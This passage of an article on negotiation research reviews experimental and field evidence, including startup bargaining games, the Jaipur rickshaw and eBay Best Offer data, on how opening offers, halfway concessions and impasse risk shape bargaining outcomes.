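| Outside option of 160 | 33.9% | 34.8% | 32.8% | 30.6% |

The fall in the first row is too small to mean much. In the second row, the entrepreneur gained 4.3 points overall, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017), while the midpoint moved the other way. An average of the two openings can't produce that result. It makes more sense if the entrepreneur's opening counted for more than the investor's, which we can check using data from individual negotiations.

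### Averages and individual pairs

The average settlement can equal the average midpoint even if no pair settles at its own midpoint. Suppose one pair opens at 20 and 60 per cent and another at 40 and 80, so their midpoints are 40 and 60. If both pairs settle at 50 because they think half is fair, the average settlement and the average midpoint are both 50, even though the openings had no effect.

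To distinguish these possibilities, we need to know whether pairs with higher openings also reach higher settlements, and by how much. Kagan and colleagues estimated this with regressions, which find the weights that best predict the investor's final share from the two opening offers. For talks with a single investor, the result is approximately

final share = 17.9 + 0.291 × entrepreneur's offer + 0.384 × investor's demand.

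For each of two investors it is

final share = 17.9 + 0.399 × entrepreneur's offer + 0.129 × investor's demand.

If every pair settled at its midpoint, both weights would be 0.5 and the constant would be zero. The constants are far from zero, and all the weights are below 0.5. Sampling error could plausibly explain the shortfall only for the weight of 0.399. Openings clearly affect the final shares, so people don't simply concede whatever is needed to reach a fixed division, but the effect is smaller than the midpoint rule implies.

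These formulas still produce averages close to the midpoint. With the average openings for one investor and no outside option, the first formula gives 55.8 per cent, compared with a midpoint of 53.9 and an actual share of 56.7. This comparison also supports reading the misprinted 46.70 as 56.70. For two investors and no outside option, the second formula gives 33.1 per cent, compared with a midpoint of 34.0 and an actual share of 32.6.

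The midpoint and the formula differ when someone makes an unusual opening. Suppose an entrepreneur offers each investor 24 per cent and one of them demands 64 per cent instead of the more typical 44. The midpoint rises by 10 points, from 34 to 44 per cent, but the formula predicts a rise of only 2.6 points, from 33.1 to 35.7. An investor who opened at 44 would give up 54 per cent of the gap between the two openings, and one who opened at 64 would give up 71 per cent. Investors who open higher therefore tend to concede most of the extra share they demand.

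Investors keep more of any extra share they demand when there is only one of them than when there are two. With a single investor, a demand 20 points higher is associated with a final share 7.7 points higher, not far from the 10 points that the midpoint rule predicts. One likely reason for the difference is that two investors cannot both get a large share. If each received the average demand of 44 per cent, the entrepreneur would keep only 11 or 12 per cent, so the entrepreneur has to negotiate a much smaller share for at least one of them, whatever they ask for.

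The first formula is equivalent to giving a weighted average of the two openings about two thirds of the weight and a fixed share of 55 per cent the remaining third. For two investors, the openings get slightly more than half of the weight, and the fixed share is about 38 per cent. The fixed share may reflect a common idea of what an investor deserves.

But it may also be partly an artefact. In a game where players can replace an offer in a second without penalty, some first offers are probably careless, which would weaken the link between openings and outcomes. The regressions for final shares also exclude failed talks, so the extreme openers who remain are likely to be the ones who gave way.

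The regressions also combine different kinds of negotiation. The single-investor regression has 1,342 observations of whether talks succeeded, 1,104 of them agreements. The 82 pairs in those sessions played at most ten rounds each, so they held no more than 820 negotiations. Each negotiation probably appears twice, once for each party, and even then the total is possible only if the regression includes both common and preferred stock. It also includes sessions with and without an outside option. Kagan and colleagues adjusted for these treatments, but the weights are averages across them, and the constant would differ between treatments.

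### What a tougher opening was worth

The same regressions link openings to the chance of a deal. With one investor, each extra point that the entrepreneur offered went with a rise of about 0.5 percentage points in the agreement rate. Each extra point that the investor demanded went with a fall of about 0.6 points. Generous openings therefore led to agreement more often but on worse terms for the person who made them. To weigh one against the other, write P for the probability of agreement:

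expected payoff = P × payoff from a deal + (1 − P) × outside option.

For an entrepreneur with no outside option, the average agreement rate of 82.9 per cent and the average share of 43.3 per cent give an expected payoff of 0.829 × 260, or about 215 points. Offering the investor 10 points more is associated with an agreement rate of 87.9 per cent and a share of 40.4 per cent, which give an expected payoff of about 213, because the extra deals add 13 points but the smaller share takes away 15. By the same calculation, offering 10 points less would give an expected payoff of about 216.

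Investors have more reason to open aggressively, because an investor who fails to agree still has 200 points. The average investor can expect 0.829 × 340 from deals and 0.171 × 200 from failures, or about 316 points in total. Demanding 10 points more lowers the agreement rate to 76.9 per cent but raises the investor's share from 56.7 to 60.5 per cent, for an expected payoff of about 326. The agreement rate would have to fall by nearly 12 percentage points, instead of 6, to cancel the gain.

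The next table adds an entrepreneur with an outside option of 160 points.

| Party and opening, one investor | Chance of a deal | Own share | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur, no outside option, average offer | 82.9% | 43.3% | 215 |
| Offers 10 points more | 87.9% | 40.4% | 213 |
| Entrepreneur with 160, average offer | 77.6% | 48.4% | 261 |
| Offers 10 points more | 82.6% | 45.4% | 253 |
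| Investor, average demand | 82.9% | 56.7% | 316 |
| Demands 10 points more | 76.9% | 60.5% | 326 |

An entrepreneur with an outside option loses about 8 points by being generous, compared with 2 for an entrepreneur without one. Both give up the same share, but avoiding a failed negotiation is worth less to the entrepreneur who would still have 160 points if it failed.

These figures illustrate the trade-off. They do not estimate what would happen if people changed their openings, because the subjects chose their own, and a stubborn entrepreneur may have both offered little and refused to move later. The calculation also applies weights from the pooled regressions to particular conditions under common stock.

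Even as a correlation, the link with agreement is imprecise. A 10-point increase in generosity could go with a rise in the agreement rate of about 3 to 7 percentage points, which would put the first entrepreneur's payoff between 208 and 218 points, at two cents a point. We therefore can't tell from the data whether that entrepreneur should be more or less generous, only that the choice probably makes little difference.

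The formula needs more care with two investors, because an entrepreneur who loses one deal can still have the other, along with half the outside option. An entrepreneur with an outside option of 160 points who gave two investors the average 32.8 per cent each could expect about 206 points. Signing only one of them on the same terms would have brought about 282, made up of 202 from the smaller startup and 80 from the remaining half of the outside option. These entrepreneurs therefore did worse by closing the second deal. Those who signed only one investor earned about 284 on average. Without an outside option, the second investor was worth only about 7 points to the entrepreneur.

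Investors who ended up investing alone also did badly. When the entrepreneur had no outside option, they received an average of 28.1 per cent of a startup with an expected value of 300 points, or about 84 points, less than the 100 they had invested. They had probably expected the other investor to join. A high agreement rate is therefore not always good for the people who agree, and counting each failed negotiation as a loss would overstate the harm of a tough opening in this experiment.

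Kagan and colleagues ran a further treatment with 96 people, in which each of two investors had 200 points and could fund the whole startup alone. An entrepreneur could therefore open tough with one investor and still get full funding from the other. Entrepreneurs failed to reach a deal with either investor less than 4 per cent of the time, with or without an outside option. The earlier draft reports that, after allowing for how much funding entrepreneurs requested, initially keeping 10 percentage points more of the company was associated with about 17 points more expected profit, compared with almost nothing in the calculation for an entrepreneur with one investor and no outside option. Investors who opened 10 percentage points higher reached agreement about 3 percentage points less often and got no detectably larger share, counting failed talks as zero.

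## Other experiments with free bargaining for money

In the startup experiment, Kagan and colleagues found that first offers predicted both the chance of a deal and the final share, but the bargainers had chosen those offers themselves. Other researchers have varied conditions such as one party's power to commit, its information or its confidence. They can then check whether the opening offers, the concessions or both changed.

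### Performance claims and the power to commit

Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, had 172 people bargain in pairs over a salary budget. Each person played the head of a department and took a general-knowledge quiz. The pair's combined score determined the budget, and both then learned who had done better. The instructions said that in earlier years the company had given the high performer 75 per cent. The high performer could therefore appeal to precedent and the low performer to equality. Bolton and Karagözoğlu call such arguments *soft leverage*, because they work only if the other side gives them some weight, whereas *hard leverage* is a power that the rules give a bargainer.

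In 29 pairs, the high and low performer bargained freely for ten minutes using written messages, and got nothing if they failed to agree. Another 29 pairs had the same rules, except that the high performer could end the talks at any moment with a final offer, which the low performer had to accept or refuse. In the last 28 pairs, the high performer made a single final offer and neither could send messages. Before bargaining, everyone privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. All figures in the table are average shares for the high performer.

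| | Free bargaining | Free bargaining with final-offer option | Final offer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair share, say high performers | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Fair share, say low performers | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| High performer opens | 72% | 73% | 65% |
| Low performer opens | 46% | 46% | |
| High performer's counteroffer | 64% | 64% | |
| Low performer's counteroffer | 45% | 54% | |
| Agreed share | 55% | 60% | 64% |
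| Failed talks | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 28 |

The option to make a final offer had no clear effect on opening offers or ideas of fairness, but it raised the high performer's share by about 5 percentage points. The evidence for this gain is moderate (one-sided p = 0.044). Only three of the 29 high performers used the option. They got 69 per cent on average and the other 26 got 58 per cent, so having the option without using it may have raised the share by about 3 points.

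The clearest change was in the low performers' counteroffers. They faced almost the same opening demand in both groups, but offered 45 per cent when the high performer had no special power and 54 per cent when the high performer could end the talks (p = 0.008). The size of the opening offer did not correlate significantly with the size of the counteroffer in either group.

The groups opened with the same demand, about 73 per cent, but their results differed depending on what the person making the demand could do next. This limits any general claim that opening offers decide the split.

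Bolton and Karagözoğlu describe the generous counteroffers as concessions, but for the midpoint rule a counteroffer is the second party's opening position. Among pairs that agreed, the two sides' first offers averaged 68 and 45 per cent without the option, and 69 and 51 per cent with it. The midpoint rose from 56.5 to 60, while the agreed share rose from 55 to 60. The high performer's concession fraction fell from about 0.57 to 0.50. So the experiment counts against the idea that the *first* offer decides the settlement, but the average midpoint of both first offers still predicts the average settlement well.

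The evidence that performance claims shape openings is less direct, because the precedent was the same in every group. High performers' first offers clustered around 75 per cent and low performers' around 50, and most people's ideas of a fair share also lay between those two numbers. Bolton and Karagözoğlu cite earlier experiments by Gächter and Riedl that did vary the precedent. Settlements changed with the precedent, though 80-20 had less influence than 66-34.

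High performers who could make only one offer asked for 65 per cent, 7 or 8 points less than those who opened in free bargaining. Bargainers therefore seem to ask for more at first partly to leave room for later concessions. The high performers with only one offer also could not send messages, which may have made them more cautious.

To explain the results, Bolton and Karagözoğlu change one assumption in Zeuthen's process. They assume that a party that refuses to concede risks ending up with the other side's favoured split, rather than with nothing as in Zeuthen's version. Neither party then gains by demanding more than its own favoured split, so the openings should be 75 and 50.

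The option to make a final offer lets the high performer get more by holding out. Suppose one low performer in five would rather have nothing than less than half. A final demand for 75 then yields 60 on average, so the high performer should accept no less than 60 during the talks. If both parties simply value money, the predicted settlement with a flexible low performer rises from 62.5, halfway between 50 and 75, to 67.5, halfway between 60 and 75.

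The model predicts the right direction, but both numbers are too high. It also predicts that one pair in five would fail to agree once the high performer had the option, but none of the 29 did. Bolton and Karagözoğlu present the model as a first approximation and suggest that people differ more in their willingness to compromise than its two types allow.

### Greedy requests and spiteful replies

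A counteroffer may also depend on how greedy the opening seems. Engler and Page (2021), in *Driving a hard bargain is a balancing act*, studied this with a 10-dollar splitting game designed to mimic the start of a negotiation. One player requested a share. The other could accept, or refuse at no cost and make a counteroffer, which the first player could only accept or reject. These rules are stricter than those of free bargaining, but they make the reply to an opening easier to study.

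A responder who receives a high request might conclude that the other player is tough and will turn down a small share, and so offer more, or might feel insulted and offer less. But a responder who makes a low counteroffer is not necessarily angry. They may take a request for 9 dollars as a bluff and expect the other player to settle for 2.

The researchers therefore also asked people what they thought the other player's minimum was. Suppose a responder believes the minimum is 3 dollars. A responder who only wants money should offer 3 and keep 7. Offering 2 makes sense as a punishment, because the responder expects the other player to refuse, leaving both with nothing.

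In what Page calls "a substantial number of cases", responders made counteroffers below the minimum they thought the other player would accept. Some of these may have been gambles, since a responder whose best guess is 3 may think 2 has a fair chance of being accepted. But responders who went far below their own estimate were probably willing to lose money to punish the other player.

Requests for slightly more than half mostly did not provoke this reaction. According to Page, players regarded such requests as "fair game", whereas softer openings risked giving away too much. The best opening was therefore a little above the equal split. This advice depends on both players knowing that they have 10 dollars to divide.

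Related evidence comes from older experiments in which refusing an offer reduced the total to be divided. If the total falls from 10 dollars to 4, a player who refuses 3 dollars and then asks for half of what remains is asking for 2, less than the rejected offer. *On gamesmen and fair men* combines results from four such studies, in which players refused roughly one first offer in six. In about 74 per cent of these refusals, the player then asked for less money than they had just turned down. These players may have cared about the proportions of the split or wanted to punish a low offer, but the counteroffers alone are not enough to tell which.

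In the 10-dollar game, the opening offer affects the outcome only through the reply, because there is no time for further concessions. Longer talks could give anger time to fade, and Benton and colleagues' subjects did concede as their deadline approached.

### Alternating and halfway offers

In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) observed much longer exchanges. In their main experiment, 510 people played ten rounds each as buyers or sellers, with up to three items to trade. The buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item were random whole numbers from 0 to 33, so only about half of the items were worth trading. Either party could make, accept, reject or withdraw price offers at any time, but neither could send messages. After the first minute, there was a 4 per cent chance every ten seconds that the talks would break down.

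Some pairs knew only their own values or costs. A second group also knew the total surplus across the three items, and a third group knew everything. Some pairs could make offers only on single items, while others could also offer a price for a bundle of two or three. The table shows how often the parties traded items with a positive surplus. It gives separate results for bundling only for the second group.

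| What the parties knew | All such items | Surplus of 8 or less | Surplus above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own values only | 76% | 57% | 91% |
| Also the total surplus, single-item offers | 72% | 54% | |
| Also the total surplus, bundles allowed | 79% | 72% | 85% |
| Everything | 82% | 81% | 79% |

In the sealed-offer model of Chatterjee and Samuelson, parties who know only their own values trade only when the surplus is at least a quarter of the range, just over 8 here. These subjects traded more than half of the items below that threshold. More information helped them trade those items, as theory predicts, but it made agreement on valuable items less likely.

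Bochet and colleagues attribute these failures to brinkmanship, which means delaying agreement at the risk of a breakdown. After the bargaining, everyone chose between lotteries and divided 5 euros with another person. When the pairs knew the surplus, deals were less likely if the bargainers chose riskier lotteries or one of them claimed more than half of the 5 euros. These traits made little difference when people knew only their own values, probably because they could not tell who was getting the larger share.

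Most subjects took turns making offers, although nobody told them to. For each series of offers on the same item or bundle, Bochet and colleagues counted how many offers after the first directly followed one from the other side. More than half did in 80 per cent of the series, and all did in 17 per cent. In the median series, three quarters did.

To measure compromise, they compared each new offer with the two most recent ones. If a party's last offer was x, the other side's latest offer is y and the party now proposes z, the measure is

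(z − x) / (y − x).

A concession can be measured as the share of the gap between the two sides' latest offers that a party closes with its next offer. The share is 0 if the party repeats its last offer, 0.5 if it proposes the midpoint between the two latest offers, and 1 if it moves all the way to the other side's offer. In the series where the parties strictly alternated, most offers either repeated the party's last position or moved halfway. Keniston and colleagues found the same preference for halfway offers in real negotiations.

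Halfway offers were the most common way of narrowing the gap, but they made up only about one offer in twenty. Bochet and colleagues count about 900 of them, and their analysis of acceptances covers about 18,000 offers. The true share may be higher if they did not classify every offer in the series that failed to alternate.

The odds that the other side would accept a halfway offer were about four times the odds for other offers that demanded the same share of the surplus. If a comparable offer had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, for example, a halfway offer would have about a 31 per cent chance. A series of offers that included at least one halfway offer also had 2.5 to 3.8 times the odds of ending in a trade. When the two sides strictly alternated offers, the odds of a trade were 5 to 9 times as high as when only one side made offers.

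These figures do not show that moving exactly halfway persuades people. Many of the other offers conceded nothing, so the advantage could come from making a large concession. A halfway offer is also easier to accept when the gap is already small, although Bochet and colleagues found that halfway offers were particularly common early on. People who want a deal may also be more likely both to make halfway offers and to accept what they are offered. Halfway offers were not assigned at random, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

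If bargainers do move halfway, the price depends on both their opening offers and when one side accepts. They settle at the midpoint of the opening offers only if the first halfway offer is accepted. Suppose a bicycle seller asks for 100, hears 60 and moves halfway to 80. If the buyer accepts, the price is the opening midpoint. If the buyer instead moves halfway, from 60 to 70, and the two continue this way, the next offers are 75, 72.5 and 73.75, and they approach 73.33. The seller then gives up two thirds of the original gap only because the seller conceded first. If the buyer had conceded first, the price would have approached 86.67.

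The offers on bundles provide some evidence about the effect of demanding more. When the parties knew the total surplus, people claimed an average of about 52 per cent of it for themselves in offers on a single item and about 78 per cent in offers on all three. In accepted offers, however, the proposer's share was no larger for bundles. So those who asked for more on a bundle either conceded most of the difference or failed to trade it. These averages cover all offers, not only first offers, and the bargainers chose when to offer a bundle.

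More information also seems to have slowed concessions. For the same surplus, demands fell by about 1.6 points a minute when people knew only their own values, but by about 0.5 when they knew everything. Some of this difference could be due to which pairs were still bargaining, since pairs that agreed early stopped making offers.

### Confidence, opening proposals and failure

In one comparison in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021), talks failed less often when the opening proposals were further apart. If tough openings caused most failures, we would expect the opposite. The experiment randomly assigned 94 people to an easy quiz and 96 to a hard one. People tend to think they have beaten others at an easy task, because they forget that the others found it easy too, and to underrate themselves after a hard one.

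The subjects then bargained in 95 pairs. Pairs that had ranked well in the quiz bargained over 39 Swiss francs, and pairs that had ranked badly over 20. Both members of a pair knew which of them had done better, but not by how much. As in Bolton and Karagözoğlu's first group, they had ten minutes of free bargaining and got nothing if they failed to agree.

Talks failed in 7 of the 47 pairs that took the easy quiz (15 per cent) and 2 of the 48 that took the hard one (4 per cent). This difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). All seven failures after the easy quiz were among the pairs bargaining over the smaller sum, 28 per cent of which failed to agree.

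Overconfident pairs with 39 francs to divide made opening proposals that were further apart than those of pairs who took the hard quiz. But they made the largest concessions, and all of them reached a deal, usually an equal split. Overconfident pairs with 20 francs started relatively close together but made the smallest concessions and often failed to reach a deal. Willingness to concede therefore predicted failure better than the distance between opening proposals did.

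It is harder to explain why people conceded less over the smaller sum. Someone who feels sure of having done well may blame a poor joint result on the partner and see no reason to concede. But the sums were not assigned at random. Pairs that received 20 francs had done worse in the quiz, so they may also have differed from the others in other ways. Only the comparison between the easy and the hard quiz isolates the effect of confidence.

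### Predicting failure from the first few seconds

Talks can also fail because one side cannot trust what the other says about how much money there is to divide. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018) gave pairs of players ten seconds to divide one of six possible sums. Only one player knew the sum. Each could see the other's offers as they changed, and neither got anything without a deal.

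Suppose that the sum is either 2 or 6 dollars and that the players want to split it equally. The uninformed player should then get 1 dollar of the smaller sum or 3 of the larger. But an informed player with 6 dollars could pretend to have only 2, pay 1 and keep 5. To remove the gain from lying, some talks must fail after the informed player claims to have 2 dollars. If p is the chance of a deal after such a claim, lying earns an average of 5p dollars and honesty earns 3, so p can be no higher than 0.6. At least 40 per cent of the talks over the smaller sum must therefore fail, even if nobody is angry or stubborn. The players could avoid all failures by always giving the uninformed player 1 dollar, but then they would not split the larger sum equally.

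Bargaining failed less often when the sum was larger, as the theory predicts. Camerer and colleagues then tested whether the early bargaining could predict failure at the deadline. They used a statistical method that selects the most useful predictors from a large number, and checked its forecasts on rounds not used to fit it. The early bargaining predicted failure about as accurately as the size of the sum did, and the two together predicted it better than either alone.

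The early bargaining and the size of the sum together predict failure better than the size of the sum alone, so some of the risk must depend on how a particular pair bargains. But a forecast that combines many features of the early bargaining does not show whether the opening offers or the first concessions mattered more. It also does not show that changing either would have led to a deal, because both could be signs that a player was determined from the start to hold out.

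### A common cause of openings and concessions

A bargainer's *aspiration*, roughly the best result they think the other side might accept, may shape both the opening offer and later concessions. Camerer and colleagues cite research in which aspirations affected initial offers, the chance of a deal and the final division.

Suppose buyers always open at 60, and an ambitious bicycle seller opens at 120 and gets 90, while a modest one opens at 100 and gets 80. Both sellers have conceded half of the gap between the opening offers, so their openings could explain the whole difference in price. The prices would also be the same if each seller kept bargaining until the price reached a target, but then the modest one would have got 80 even after opening at 120.

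Adjusting statistically for concessions does not solve this problem, because the target affects concessions too. Adjusting for personality may help, but only for traits that were measured. Bochet and colleagues found that risk tolerance and the willingness to claim more than half were related to people's initial demands, the timing of their offers and how often they split the difference. These traits were measured after bargaining, so how it went might have influenced the answers, but neither the treatment nor the earnings seemed to affect them. The same traits therefore probably influenced both the opening offers and the concessions.

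Colzani and Santos-Pinto varied confidence at random, so their experiment provides stronger evidence that one cause can affect both opening offers and concessions. It also shows that the resulting bias in comparisons of individual bargainers can go either way. If confident people open high and concede little, the comparison will exaggerate the benefit of a high opening. If they open high and then concede a lot, as the overconfident pairs did when they had 39 francs to divide, the comparison may make high openings look less useful than they are. Researchers therefore can't correct for aspirations by assuming that an opening's true effect is always smaller than it appears.

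## Records of real negotiations

People outside the laboratory also choose their own opening offers, so unobserved aspirations are just as much of a problem in records of real bargaining. The records also rarely include the parties' reservation values. But these negotiators had their own or their employer's money at stake, and some data sets cover millions of negotiations. The records are a good check on whether habits found in students also appear among car dealers, insurers and governments.

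### Placing each offer between the last two

Keniston and colleagues collected complete sequences of offers from seven settings. Like Bochet and colleagues, they measured each concession as a share of the gap between the two latest offers, which makes concessions in car sales, taxi fares and lawsuits comparable. In the American wholesale market for used cars, the first offer is the highest auction bid. If it is below the seller's secret minimum, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, walk away or name a price.

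In the table, a halfway offer is one that closes between 49.5% and 50.5% of the gap. The last column compares the acceptance rate of halfway offers with that of other offers in the same round, after adjusting for the size of the concession.

| Setting | Offers measured | Talks that succeed | Halfway offers | Offers accepted | Extra acceptance if halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale used cars, US | 33,356 | 59% | 18% | 38% | 12.0 points |
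| Injury claims, US | 208,463 | 94% | 4% | 34% | 21.9 points |
| TV game show, Spain | 714 | 91% | 14% | 26% | 15.1 points |
| Auto rickshaw fares, Jaipur | 2,986 | 39% | 19% | 20% | 5.7 points (could be chance) |
| Homes, Colorado | 176 | 73% | 8% | 73% | 15.8 points (could be chance) |
| Trade tariffs, 1950–51 | 46,985 | 8% | 17% | 7% | 6.8 points |
| eBay | 9,789,903 | 29% | 12% | 20% | 8.5 points |

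If offers were spread evenly between the two latest positions, about 1 per cent would count as halfway. The actual share was well above that in every setting, even injury claims, but in each one at least four offers in five were not halfway. Many people repeated their last offer, and in every setting except housing, the average concession was less than half of the gap in every round.

The measure is an awkward fit for two of the settings. The housing records contain no counteroffers from sellers, so a halfway offer there is midway between the asking price and the buyer's own earlier bid. For tariffs, Keniston and colleagues treated zero as the first request and the existing tariff as the reply. The peak at one half therefore means that countries often asked each other to halve a tariff, not that they split the difference between one side's offer and the other's.

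### Which offers the other side accepts

In the experiment by Bochet and colleagues, halfway offers might have succeeded only because they were large concessions. Keniston and colleagues can largely rule this out because they have enough data to compare halfway offers with offers of almost the same size. In five of the seven settings, the other side was more likely to accept a halfway offer than one that was slightly *more* generous. For example, a car seller would be more likely to accept a bid that closed exactly half of the gap than one that closed 52% of it. The same pattern appears in the rickshaw and housing data, but these contain too few similar offers to be sure of it.

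People who make halfway offers may still differ from others, for instance by being more pleasant to deal with. The rickshaw data from Jaipur partly address this problem, because some surveyors followed a written script of counteroffers instead of choosing their own. The drivers they bargained with did not know about the study. Halfway offers did better in the scripted talks too, especially when the surveyor had made the first offer. These talks are closer to an experiment, although whether a scripted offer was halfway still depended on what the driver had just asked for.

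*Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the research, adds that halfway offers were less likely to make the other side leave. In injury claims, an offer was also 14 percentage points more likely to be halfway if the other side had just made a halfway offer. The increase was 12 or 13 points on eBay and almost zero among car dealers and rickshaw drivers.

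### Latest offers and opening offers

These findings concern the latest-offer midpoint, so they don't by themselves support Raiffa's rule about openings. Keniston and colleagues compared the two midpoints directly. Suppose a seller asks for 100, the buyer offers 50, the seller comes down to 90 and the buyer goes up to 70. The midpoint of the latest offers is 80 and the midpoint of the openings is 75. If bargainers aimed for the midpoint of the openings, offers of 75 should be common at this stage.

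Offers halfway between an earlier pair of offers were much less common than offers halfway between the latest two. In the used-car data, 18 per cent of offers were halfway between the latest two, and 5 per cent were halfway between an earlier pair. The figures were 12 and 4 per cent on eBay, and 4 and 2 per cent for injury claims. The difference remained when Keniston and colleagues left out offers that were halfway between both pairs. Bargainers thus seem to lose interest in the opening midpoint once both sides have moved away from it.

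The records for three settings also include a number that one side kept secret. Car sellers had a reserve price, insurers had an estimate of the loss, and some eBay sellers had set a price at which the site would automatically accept or decline offers. Most of the evidence suggested that people moved halfway between the two offers on the table, rather than halfway between the other side's offer and their own secret number.

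In six settings (the tariff data could not be used), the third offer was less likely to be halfway between the two openings when the buyer's opening was a very small fraction of the seller's. In the game show, the rickshaw fares and the housing data, halfway offers were most common when the lower opening was between 60 and 90 per cent of the higher one. So a bicycle buyer who answers a demand for 100 with 20 instead of 60 moves the midpoint from 80 to 60, but also makes the seller less likely to offer it. This may be one reason an extreme opening usually changes the price by less than the midpoint rule implies, as it did in Kagan and colleagues' startup experiment.

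### Used-car prices and the opening midpoint

The used-car averages seem at first to support Raiffa's rule. The average auction bid was $7,444 and the average counteroffer from the seller was $8,918, which gives a midpoint of $8,181. The average accepted price was $7,987, only $194 lower. On these figures, sellers made 63 per cent of the concessions and buyers 37 per cent. (The paper's table of averages gives the accepted price as $7,897, probably because someone swapped two digits. The sellers' share would then be 69 per cent.)

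However, the average opening offers cover all the negotiations, while the average accepted price covers only the 59 per cent that succeeded. If the cars that sold were just 2.4 per cent cheaper than the average car in the data, they sold, on average, at the midpoint between their own opening offers. If they were more expensive than average, sellers conceded even more than the averages suggest.

This comparison of averages can be misleading, as data from other settings show. The average accepted price of a home was $469,658, above the average asking price of $460,849, even though Keniston and colleagues had excluded offers above the asking price. Deals must therefore have been more common for expensive homes. On eBay the bias ran the other way. The average asking price was $151, the average first bid was $89 and the average accepted price was $91. These averages would imply that sellers gave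 up 96 per cent of the gap between the asking price and the first bid, but sellers who made a counteroffer typically gave up about 42 per cent of it. Cheap items probably sold more often than expensive ones.

This problem affects the game show less, because 91 per cent of its negotiations succeeded. A contestant had three minutes to find a passer-by who could answer a question and to agree on a price for the answer. On average, contestants offered €19.50, passers-by asked for €124, and they settled at €55, well below the midpoint of €72. The failed talks could explain the difference only if their midpoints averaged about €240. More likely, passers-by often asked for more than the contestant could pay, because only the contestant knew how much money was available. At the first question the contestant had only €100, so the average demand would have exceeded the whole sum. Raiffa's condition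 that the midpoint must lie within the bargaining zone may well have failed in many of these talks.

Keniston and colleagues also left out every negotiation with fewer than three offers. This excluded sellers who immediately accepted the auction bid for their car, conceding the whole gap between it and the price they would have asked for, and buyers who accepted the seller's first price, conceding the whole gap between it and their bid. The remaining negotiations were the ones most likely to end at a price in the middle.

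Looking only at counteroffers can also give the wrong impression of who conceded more. Car buyers closed an average of 39 per cent of the gap with their first counteroffer and sellers only 18 per cent with their next one, yet the average price was nearer to the buyers' opening offer. The measure leaves out acceptance, which can be the largest concession. If a buyer opens at 7,444, the seller asks for 8,918 and the buyer goes up by 39 per cent of the gap, the new bid is about 8,019. A seller who accepts it has given up 61 per cent of the gap without making a second offer.

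### How often bargaining fails on eBay

On eBay's Best Offer system, a seller lists an item at a fixed price and invites buyers to propose a lower one. The seller has 48 hours to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer, and each side can make up to three offers. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied more than 25 million listings where buyers and sellers bargained this way. One third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, the outcome that models like Rubinstein's predict. Most of the others ended in a later agreement or no agreement.

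When bargaining on eBay continued, the two sides tended to make gradual, reciprocal concessions, which the existing models could not explain. This fits better with the experiments in which people matched a scripted opponent's concessions than with the online machine sale studied by Nagler and colleagues, where the size of a concession did not depend on the other side's last one. But the correlation between the two sides' concessions on eBay could also come from the items. For example, if both parties know that the asking price for a used phone is far above the usual price, the seller has more room to come down and the buyer may start low and come up in large steps, without either one reciprocating.

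*Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 26.5 million negotiations from the same data, after removing errors and invalid offers. Of these, 11.8 million, or 44 per cent, led to a sale. The negotiations concerned only 18.8 million products, so if each product sold at most once, up to 63 per cent of them found a buyer through bargaining. Some of the failed talks therefore did the seller little harm, because another buyer made a better offer. A buyer who fails can often find a similar item elsewhere on the site.

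In other failed negotiations, both sides could have gained from a deal. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimated a range for the parties' private values from the offers they made, accepted and refused. A buyer who agrees to pay 80, for instance, must normally value the item at 80 or more. They conclude that, for the median product, 37 per cent of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some of this loss is unavoidable when both sides keep their limits private, but it doesn't show how much of the 37 per cent comes from openings that were too tough.

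### How low a buyer can start

Martin Schweinsberg, Hannes Petrowsky, Burkhardt Funk and David Loschelder examined that question in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023), again with about 26 million eBay negotiations. They treated the asking price as given and expressed each buyer's first offer as a percentage of it. Lower first offers went with lower final prices, and the relationship was roughly linear. Teichmann and colleagues found that, among negotiations that ended in a sale, a first offer 10 percentage points lower went with a price about 8 points lower.

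The risk of impasse did not follow a straight line. The university's notice on the research, *Study reveals ideal first offer in negotiations* (2023), divides it into three zones:

| First offer, as a share of the asking price | Risk of impasse as offers get lower |
|---|---|
| 100% to 90% ("safety zone") | falls |
| 90% to 20% ("acceleration zone") | rises steadily |
| Below 20% ("saturation zone") | stays about the same |

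The fall in the safety zone is a reason not to read these results as cause and effect. No seller should prefer an offer of 90 to one of 99 for the same item, so the buyers or items with the smallest discounts probably differed in some other way. The boundary also depends on timing. Teichmann and colleagues found that when the offer came some time after the listing, the risk stayed low until offers fell below about 85 per cent of the asking price. Early offers had no safe range, perhaps because a seller who has just listed an item still hopes for a better bid. It is unclear how early these offers were, because Teichmann and colleagues describe the cut-off as one standard deviation below the average delay. The average was 34 days and the standard deviation 66, which would put the cut-off before the listing.

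*Understanding the first-offer conundrum* recommends a first offer of 80 per cent of the asking price across all products. The risk is already rising at that level, so a buyer who follows the advice accepts some extra risk for a lower price. But the recommendation ranges from 33 to 95 per cent, depending on the type of product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minds losing it.

A buyer who values an item more can do better with a higher offer, even when the seller is the same. Suppose that an offer of $80 on an item listed at $100 leads to a deal 60 per cent of the time, at an average price of $85. Teichmann and colleagues' estimates imply that an offer of $70 would lower the price to about $77 and the chance of a deal to about 49 per cent. If a buyer loses nothing when there is no deal, the lower offer raises the expected gain from $9 to about $11 for someone who values the item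 at $100, but reduces it from $39 to about $36 for someone who values it at $150.

Offers at simple fractions of the asking price, such as a half, two thirds or three quarters, were less likely to end in impasse than offers slightly above or below them. An offer of $50 on a $100 item, for example, was less likely to fail than one of $51. Keniston and colleagues also found that eBay buyers' first offers were exactly half the asking price unusually often. These buyers may have been splitting the difference between the asking price and zero, or may just have liked a round fraction.

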